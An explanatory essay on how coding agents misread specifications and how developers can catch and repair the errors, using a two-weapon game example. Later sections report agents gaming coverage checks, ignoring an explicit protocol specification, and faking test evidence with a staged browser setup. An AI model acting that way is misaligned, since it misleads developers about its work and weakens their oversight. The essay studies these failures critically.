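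OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the description exactly would fail.

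Other tests were too lenient. The engineers picked this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents flagged it in only 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of 100 random tasks, had already found in February that lenient tests were the most common problem, and that some barely checked the feature.

These faults can move a score in either direction. The best result on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the 80 points must come from broken tasks. The models may have passed those tasks because the tests were too easy or because they guessed or had memorized a missing detail, and we can't tell which from the score.

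The faults also affect some of the research on unclear requests, because Vijayvargiya et al. and Kim et al. used tasks from these benchmarks to measure how much missing information hurts agents. Their comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute scores, because each task had the same tests in every condition. But a test that enforces an arbitrary detail can make that detail look more important than it would be to a real developer.

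For their own project, the developer can ask the agent to name the rule behind every expected value in its tests. If a value has no rule, the developer should remove that check or add the missing rule to the table. The developer would keep a test that the sword does 8.5 damage, but probably not one that checks the exact wording of the combat log.

### Types that keep the hands apart

A test checks particular cases, but the developer can also make some mistakes impossible to run. A type is a label that tells the compiler what kind of value something is. Now that the port is finished, the developer can replace the positions in the list with a separate type for each hand. This version uses TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript that checks types before the program runs:

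```typescript
type MainHand = { hand: "main"; average: number };
type OffHand = { hand: "off"; average: number };

function offHandDamage(weapon: OffHand, strength: number): number {
  const added = strength > 0 ? strength / 2 : strength;
  return weapon.average + added;
}

const sword: MainHand = { hand: "main", average: 4.5 };
offHandDamage(sword, 4);    // error: MainHand is not OffHand
```

The compiler rejects the last line, so an agent can't accidentally apply the off-hand rule to the sword. That case needs no test, and the compiler will make the same check on code added later.

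The types don't contain the Strength rule, though. An agent that still believed the main weapon should get half the bonus could write a `mainHandDamage` function that halves the bonus, and the compiler would accept it. The compiler would also accept a sword mislabelled as an off-hand weapon. Types are most useful for facts that many parts of a program rely on, such as which weapon is in which hand.

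### Contracts for every run

A contract is a condition that must be true whenever a piece of code runs. A precondition applies before a function starts and a postcondition after it finishes. The programming language Eiffel made such conditions part of ordinary programs, and developers can write simple ones in most languages as assertions. For two weapons, the developer could write:

```python
assert main_gain >= off_hand_gain
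```

Here each gain is the amount of Strength added to that weapon. The agent's first version would violate this condition for any character with a positive bonus, because it added 2 to the sword and 4 to the dagger. The developer doesn't have to choose the right input in advance, but the check can fail only when the program runs with such a character.

Language models can also write useful contracts. Lahiri reports that conditions generated by models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from large Java projects. An older automatic tool had missed some of the bugs they caught.

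A contract can also be true of correct code and still allow a lot of wrong code. If a function added no Strength to either weapon, both gains would be 0 and the assertion above would pass. Lahiri gives a similar example, in which GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it as "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it because it doesn't require every shared element to appear in the result.

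Two measurements can help find such gaps. A specification is sound if it accepts correct results and complete if it rejects wrong ones. To estimate completeness, somebody takes a correct result, changes it in several ways, and counts how many of the wrong results the specification rejects. The developer can do this for three possible contracts, using a Strength bonus of 4:

- A: the main weapon gains at least as much as the off-hand weapon.
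- B: the off-hand weapon gains half as much as the main weapon.
- C: the main weapon gains the full bonus and the off-hand weapon gains half of it.

All three accept the correct result, in which the sword gains 4 and the dagger 2. They differ on wrong results:

| Wrong result (sword, dagger) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 (swapped) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2 (both halved) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
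| 4, 4 (neither halved) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 0, 0 (no Strength) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Wrong results rejected | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Contract A is still useful because it catches the swap and will stay valid if the developer later changes "half" to "a third". The scores depend on which mistakes somebody thought to include and on having a correct result, which has to come from the developer. If an agent provided 2 and 4 as the correct result, contract C would look wrong.

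### Proofs about every input

Assertions check only the inputs that the program receives. A program verifier can prove that code meets its specification for all valid inputs. Dafny, for example, is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the specification next to the code, and the verifier either finds a proof or rejects the code.

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, use Dafny to take this idea further. In their language, the programmer writes only the specification. A language model writes the code and the proofs, and Dafny checks them. For an ordinary function, the model must also prove that the specification leaves it no choice about the output. Let pre(x) mean that x is a valid input and q(x, o) that the specification allows output o for it. The model has to prove that

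pre(x) and q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂.

It must also prove that every valid input has at least one allowed output. Together, these proofs mean that each valid input has exactly one allowed output.

Contract A would fail this requirement because it allows gains of 4 and 2 but also 4 and 0. The requirement is therefore useful against underspecification, but it doesn't protect against the original misreading. "The weapon at index 1 gains half the bonus, and the weapon at index 0 gains all of it" gives exactly one result for each character, so it would pass. A model could write matching code and prove that it satisfies this statement, but the proof can't establish that the developer wanted that behavior, and the sword would still do 6.5 damage.

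The method is also expensive. Henniger and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 implement three programs from specifications of 70, 81 and 166 lines. The code and proofs cost about $360, and the 81-line specification, for a compression program, took 6.3 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished much faster and more cheaply, but some of its programs ran hundreds of times slower than Claude's. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, its optimized solver took 47.8 seconds and Claude's took 0.13. Both solvers met the same specification, which didn't cover speed. A user's need for a fast program would therefore still be an implicit requirement, which the proofs don't cover.

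The language can't describe programs whose parts run at the same time and share data. A few tests are enough for a damage formula. Proofs make more sense for small pieces of software where an error could cause serious harm. Lahiri describes a system that has produced verified code for reading 20 standard network formats, which attackers often try to exploit.

### Checking the specification itself

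No program can decide by itself whether a specification matches what the developer wants. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Several methods can still point the user to likely mistakes.

#### Testing it against known results

The soundness and completeness tests above need only examples of correct results and plausible mistakes, not finished code. In one evaluation of specifications that people had already reviewed, automatic tests of this kind found three with the wrong quality rating and two with inconsistencies caused by copying errors.

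#### Stating the same rule twice

Henniger and colleagues recommend repetition in specifications, although programmers normally avoid it, because it can expose contradictions. In one of their examples, the specification gives a formula for converting a number to text and separately requires every character to be no higher than the digit 9. If the programmer mistypes the formula so that it takes two digits at a time, it conflicts with that requirement and the verifier reports an error. Failed proofs exposed four mistakes in the 4,088-line specification of their own compiler while they were drafting it.

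The developer of the two-weapon game could combine the misread rule with contract A. The rule adds 2 to the sword and 4 to the dagger, which contract A forbids, so no program can satisfy both. But the two statements have to come from different considerations. If the agent derives both from its belief that "second" means index 1, they will be consistent but wrong.

#### Comparing independent programs

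Comparing separately written programs can expose an unclear specification as well as an unclear request. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two models. They may still make the same mistake, as some of Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

#### Showing the user concrete cases

Most people can judge a result more easily than a formula. A developer who can't read Dafny can still see that a dagger shouldn't hit harder than a sword. The best cases to show are those where plausible readings of the request give different results, plus a few where the result should stay the same.

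A specification for existing software has to cover the behaviour that should stay the same as well as the new behaviour. Lahiri lists this as an unsolved problem, since part of what the developer wants is recorded only in the current code and its tests. In the two-weapon game, even a perfect specification of the Strength rule for strikes could let an agent change thrown weapons or monsters. The developer should also save tests for a thrown dagger's 7.5 damage from rule R5 and for the damage of one monster with two weapons. If an agent applies the new rule too widely, those tests will fail even though every test of the new rule passes.

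## Reviewing, diagnosing and repairing a wrong change

The agent's first version of the Strength rule is four tidy lines, and a busy reviewer might approve it in under a minute. Its comment mentions "the second weapon", and the agent reports that the second weapon now gets half Strength and all tests pass. The code does what the report describes, but both come from the same misreading. To catch the error, the reviewer has to compare the code with what the developer wanted, which requires knowing that the weapon at index 1 is the sword.

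### How well developers know code that an agent wrote

The developer knows the intent better than anyone, but may not know the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Without looking at the full files, each student then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

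The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a difference researchers usually consider large. All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did only slightly better, although it started with better code.

How the agent group handled the agent's edits was also related to their scores. Some students appear in more than one row.

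| What they did with the edits | Students | Questions about their code | Earlier quiz on web programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next prompt without reviewing | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Changed or rejected them | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

Students who went file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for this, but the groups are too small to prove much. Even the students who went file by file scored below the chatbot group's average, so reading an edit may not teach people as much as writing the code.

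The study didn't test whether the students would notice a misreading. They were also building a small game for course credit, with an older model (GPT-4.1), and professionals may take more care over code they have to maintain. But some students saw no need to review the code because they could preview the page. A developer who previews the two-weapon game instead of reviewing the code will see a character attacking with two weapons and doing about the right total damage.

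### When there are too many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do.

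| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approval by a person without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that the extra pull requests got less attention, although a reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

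Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI code more than other code. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures are especially weak evidence about specification errors, because nobody reverts a change until somebody notices that it's wrong, and players could take much longer than two weeks to notice a weak sword.

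### What an experienced reviewer can catch

People who know a project well catch problems that tests miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. After METR used the 68% figure to adjust for strict and inconsistent reviewing, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests still would not have been merged.

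Some of the rejected patches had poor style or broke other code, and others didn't solve the reported problem. The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Some of these errors may have come from misreading the problem, but METR's categories don't separate misreadings from ordinary bugs. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewers, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

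Some developers would rather improve the tests than the review. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes working at Centaur, a processor company that didn't review code by default. About 1,000 machines ran tests day and night, most of them on newly generated inputs, and the company shipped fewer than one serious user-visible bug a year. Luu is therefore comfortable shipping agents' code without human review if the tests are good enough, and says the same approach has worked on every kind of software he has tried.

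This is a strong argument about bugs, and an agent can write far more code than anyone can read. But a generated test still needs a way to determine whether a result is correct. Much of a processor's correct behaviour is already known because it has to run existing programs, whereas the half-Strength rule is new, so the developer has to supply its expected results.

In either approach, somebody has to compare the program's behaviour with the developer's intent. The developer can make this easier by asking for a table of what changed instead of a summary. Suppose both weapons added the full Strength bonus before the change. With a bonus of 4, the agent would have to report:

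| Weapon | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sword, main hand | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Dagger, off hand | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The developer doesn't need to read any code to see that the wrong weapon lost damage. If another agent reviews the change, it needs the intended numbers as well as the code and the report.

### How the error spreads

If nobody makes this comparison and the change becomes part of the game, agents may not find the error later by themselves. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of the episodes in their session logs. In 91.49% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The last figure is probably too low because the study left out mistakes that agents fixed before anybody objected.

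Problems also tend to recur from one session to the next. After a session with at least one misalignment, the chance of another in the project's next session was 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without one. Each kind of problem was also more likely than usual to be followed by another of the same kind. Uncorrected errors could explain some of this, but so could harder projects or developers who complain more.

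In the two-weapon game, the error first spreads into combat. Suppose the sword hits 75% of the time and the dagger 50%, because of the off-hand penalty. The expected damage per round is

- intended rule: 0.75 × 8.5 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 9.125
- agent's rule: 0.75 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 8.625.

The totals were equal when both weapons always hit. Now the agent's rule costs the character half a point per round, because it moves 2 points of damage from the weapon that usually hits to the one that often misses. If the hit chances are p_m for the main weapon and p_o for the off-hand weapon, and S is the Strength bonus, the loss is

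(p_m − p_o) × S / 2.

A half-point difference is hard to notice in play. If the sword rolls an eight-sided die and the dagger a six-sided one, damage in a single round typically varies by about 5 points either way. A tester would need to record around 440 rounds before that difference could be clearly distinguished from luck (twice the standard error).

The next change adds shields. A character with a shield in the off hand and a sword in the main hand has the list `[shield, sword]`, so the sword is still at index 1 and does 6.5 damage instead of 8.5. There is no dagger to make up the difference, and players complain that the sword is weak.

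The developer asks another agent to fix this, and it raises the sword's average damage from 4.5 to 6.5. The agent tests a character with a Strength bonus of 4, who now does 6.5 + 2 = 8.5 damage, as intended. But the original error is still there, and the new one cancels it out only when the bonus is 4. A character with no bonus does 6.5 damage instead of 4.5, and one with a bonus of 6 does 9.5 instead of 10.5.

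By this time, the misreading may also appear in several other places:

- A test expects 6.5 damage from the weapon at index 1.
- A comment in the shield code explains that the main weapon gets half Strength.
- The project's `CLAUDE.md` file contains the same rule.
- The guide for players recommends the dagger to strong characters.

Checking the rule against a second source is normally good practice, but here an agent will find four sources that agree because they all come from the original mistake. They look like independent evidence, and only the developer's memory or an old design note may still contradict them.

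### Telling a misreading from other failures

When the developer finally notices the error, the right response depends on its cause. Better wording can prevent a misreading, but it won't help much if the agent understood the request and did something else. The developer can test this by stating the request explicitly and running the task again:

1. Go back to a copy of the code from before the wrong change, including its tests and instruction files.
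2. Start a new session with the same model and harness, so that the earlier conversation can't influence it.
3. State the rule exactly, naming `weapons[0]`, and give an example that tells the two readings apart, such as 5.5 damage for the dagger with a bonus of 4.
4. Check the result by running the program.

If the fault disappears, the agent probably misread the original request. If it stays, there are at least three other explanations.

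| Possible cause | What the developer might see | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent explains the rule correctly but keeps getting the code wrong | A smaller task or a stronger model |
| Disregard | The agent gives a reason for doing something else | A check that the agent can't change |
| Specification gaming | The examples in the request pass, but others fail | Cases the agent hasn't seen |

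For example, an agent could game the request by writing code that returns 5.5 whenever the weapon is a dagger and the bonus is 4. A test with a bonus of 6, where the dagger should do 6.5 damage and the sword 10.5, would reveal this.

#### An agent that had the details and ignored them

MacIver's *How I've been using Claude Code* describes a case in which clearer wording would probably not have helped. MacIver works on Hegel, a library for testing software, whose parts communicate through a protocol that carries many separate conversations over a single connection. He gave Claude a detailed specification of this protocol. Claude decided it was too complicated and chose a "pragmatic" solution that sent every message through the channel meant for control messages. MacIver then wrote the first version of the protocol himself.

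The request was already explicit, and Claude gave a reason for departing from it, so this looks like disregard. It also resembles the specification satisficing that Wang and Zhang described. But inability may have contributed, since an agent might call a design too complicated because it can't build it. MacIver's short account doesn't include the specification or the agent's full reasoning, so we can't rule this out.

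Another of his examples is closer to specification gaming. The team required tests to run 100% of the code, and Claude lowered that requirement to 30% in one project. MacIver later added a script that lets the number of untested lines go down but not up, and told Claude not to change the script without permission. Claude mostly obeys, but when a line is hard to test, it often tries to exclude the line from the count.

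Reviewers can easily miss this kind of shortcut. MacIver was used to reviewing code by competent colleagues trying to do the job properly, so he looked for misunderstandings and design problems. With an agent, he also has to look for cases where it "took a shortcut that completely undermines the entire point of the feature". He now reviews the tests at least as carefully as the code.

#### What the rerun can't show

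One successful rerun may be luck. If the agent gets the rule wrong 40% of the time regardless of the wording, a single rerun would still succeed 60% of the time. Five in a row would all succeed only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so several successful reruns are more convincing than one. The developer should also rerun the original wording a few times. If it succeeds just as often, the new wording may not have made the difference.

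Several successful reruns still don't prove that the agent first failed because it misread the request. The explicit request also makes the task easier, because the agent no longer has to find out which hand index 0 stands for, so an agent that was bad at searching the project would improve too. An agent that ignored a vague request because the work seemed unnecessary might also comply with a firmer one.

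If the fault stays, the cause is also uncertain, because the new request might contain another ambiguity or an old test might contradict it. There seems to be no published study of how often this method identifies the right cause, so it's best to treat the result as a clue.

Asking the agent for the cause is less reliable than running the code. Luu asked agents when a bug had entered a program, and about half of their explanations were completely wrong. Making the agents test their explanations by running code eliminated most of the wrong answers.

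When an agent says a test confirms its diagnosis, somebody should check what it ran. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to find the change that had broken part of a user interface. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and claimed to have confirmed it with a test. Luu asked for a video, and Codex produced one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. When he tried both versions by hand, he found that the evidence was fake. Codex had built an artificial browser setup that produced the expected failure.

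### Is a misreading misalignment?

People in AI safety disagree about whether an honest misreading counts as misalignment. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it misunderstands an instruction or doesn't know enough about the person's preferences. In his example, an AI that buys apples because it thinks its user likes them is aligned even if the user prefers oranges. By this definition, an agent that sincerely took "second" to mean index 1 was aligned but mistaken.

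Tang and colleagues call the same error misalignment if the developer objects to it, whatever the agent intended. Their categories include faulty code from an agent that understood the task.

Christiano prefers the narrow definition mainly because it separates different problems. An assistant who learns more about you will make fewer mistakes about what you want, but this doesn't change whether they are trying to help. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he thinks it would include many problems that are less urgent and probably need different solutions. Developers can give more information to an agent that misreads requests. More information won't fix an agent that understands what they want but pursues something else, and it could make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

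One reason for using the broad definition is that a log shows what the developer asked for, what the agent did and how the developer reacted, but rarely what the agent was trying to do. Tang and colleagues also argue that an agent in a long session has to keep up with what the developer wants as the task changes. If it fails, the developer has to notice and correct the failure, whatever the reason. A measure that left out honest mistakes would miss much of that work.

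It can also be hard to say what a language model is "trying" to do. MacIver's account fits two explanations. Claude may have believed that he would be happy with a simpler protocol, in which case it was aligned in Christiano's sense but wrong about what MacIver wanted. Or it may have recognized that he wanted the full protocol and chosen the easier job anyway.

The broad definition works well for measuring how much trouble agents cause, but the narrow one is better for judging how dangerous they might be. Many cases of "misalignment" in coding sessions are misreadings and bugs, so a high rate doesn't show that agents have goals of their own, though it doesn't show that they are harmless either. The rerun can help a little with judging the danger, since an agent that keeps ignoring an explicit request is more worrying than one that does the right thing once it has the facts.

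### Correcting the specification first

The developer should correct whatever allowed or recorded the misreading before anyone changes the code. In the two-weapon game, this means replacing "the second weapon" with "the off-hand weapon" in the request, correcting the rule in `CLAUDE.md`, and changing the sword's expected damage in the test to 8.5. Otherwise, the next agent could read the old test or instruction file and put the error back.

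The developer then has to find everything built on the error, and it helps to know when the error started. Git, the most common tool for storing a project's history, can find the commit where a test began to fail with `git bisect`. The command tests a commit in the middle of the history, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. With 500 commits, it needs about nine tests. A test of the sword's damage in combat would find the agent's original change.

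From there, the developer can have an agent look for three kinds of dependence:

- Code that calls `average_damage`, or contains its own copy of the rule.
- Tests, comments and documents that mention the rule or the numbers 6.5 and 7.5.
- Later changes that somebody made because of the wrong results.

A search can find most of the first two kinds, and running the old and corrected versions on the same random characters will show which results change. The third kind is harder to find, because the code containing a number that somebody adjusted to make up for the error may not refer to Strength. The developer has to review the later commits that affect weapons, monsters or combat and work out why each number changed.

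| What the search finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| Wrong condition in `average_damage` | Give the off-hand weapon half the bonus |
| Comment in the shield code | Correct it |
| Sword's average damage of 6.5 | Change it back to 4.5 |
| Monsters balanced around 8.625 damage per round | Developer decides whether to adjust them |
| Advice in the players' guide | Rewrite it |

If the developer corrects the formula but misses the sword's new average, the sword will do 6.5 + 4 = 10.5 damage. It will then be too strong instead of too weak, and somebody might blame the correction.

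### Reverting or patching

Reverting a commit undoes all of its changes, including any the developer has forgotten. The agent can then start again from code that doesn't suggest the wrong reading. This is usually the better choice soon after the change, when little else depends on it. Reverting gets harder as more code comes to depend on the change. For example, if the shield code now calls `average_damage`, reverting the commit that created the function will break shields.

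Patching keeps the later work, but the obvious patch may be incomplete. Luu describes a program for playing the board game Azul that made a terrible move. Its author had Claude add fixes until it stopped making that move, but the underlying problems remained, so the program went on making other bad moves. A similar patch in the two-weapon game would give the sword full Strength whenever the character holds a shield. The complaints about shields would stop, but a character with a sword and dagger would still have the bonuses the wrong way round.

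Changing `index == 1` to `index == 0` fixes the real cause, but the function must also follow rules R3 (Strength penalties) and R4 (a single weapon):

```python
def average_damage(index, strength_bonus):
    off_hand = index == 0 and len(weapons) == 2
    if off_hand and strength_bonus > 0:
        strength_bonus = strength_bonus / 2
    return weapons[index].average + strength_bonus
```

The developer can also combine the two approaches by reverting the original change on a separate copy of the project and adding back the later changes one at a time. This takes longer, but it lets the developer check each later change against the corrected rule. It makes most sense when several agents have built on the error and nobody is sure which of their changes are sound.

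Changes made during a failed repair also need to be undone. While fixing a bug in another of his programs, MacIver changed a function call because Claude had suggested the wrong cause. He rejected that explanation but forgot to undo the change, which later caused another problem. In the same repair, he accidentally deleted some tests while tidying a file by hand. He restored the old file and had Claude write a script to tidy it instead. Committing each attempt separately makes such mistakes easier to undo.

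Neither a revert nor a patch can undo what players have already done. Some may have spent their gold on better daggers because daggers hit harder. The correction will weaken their characters, so the developer should announce it and perhaps let them exchange their weapons.
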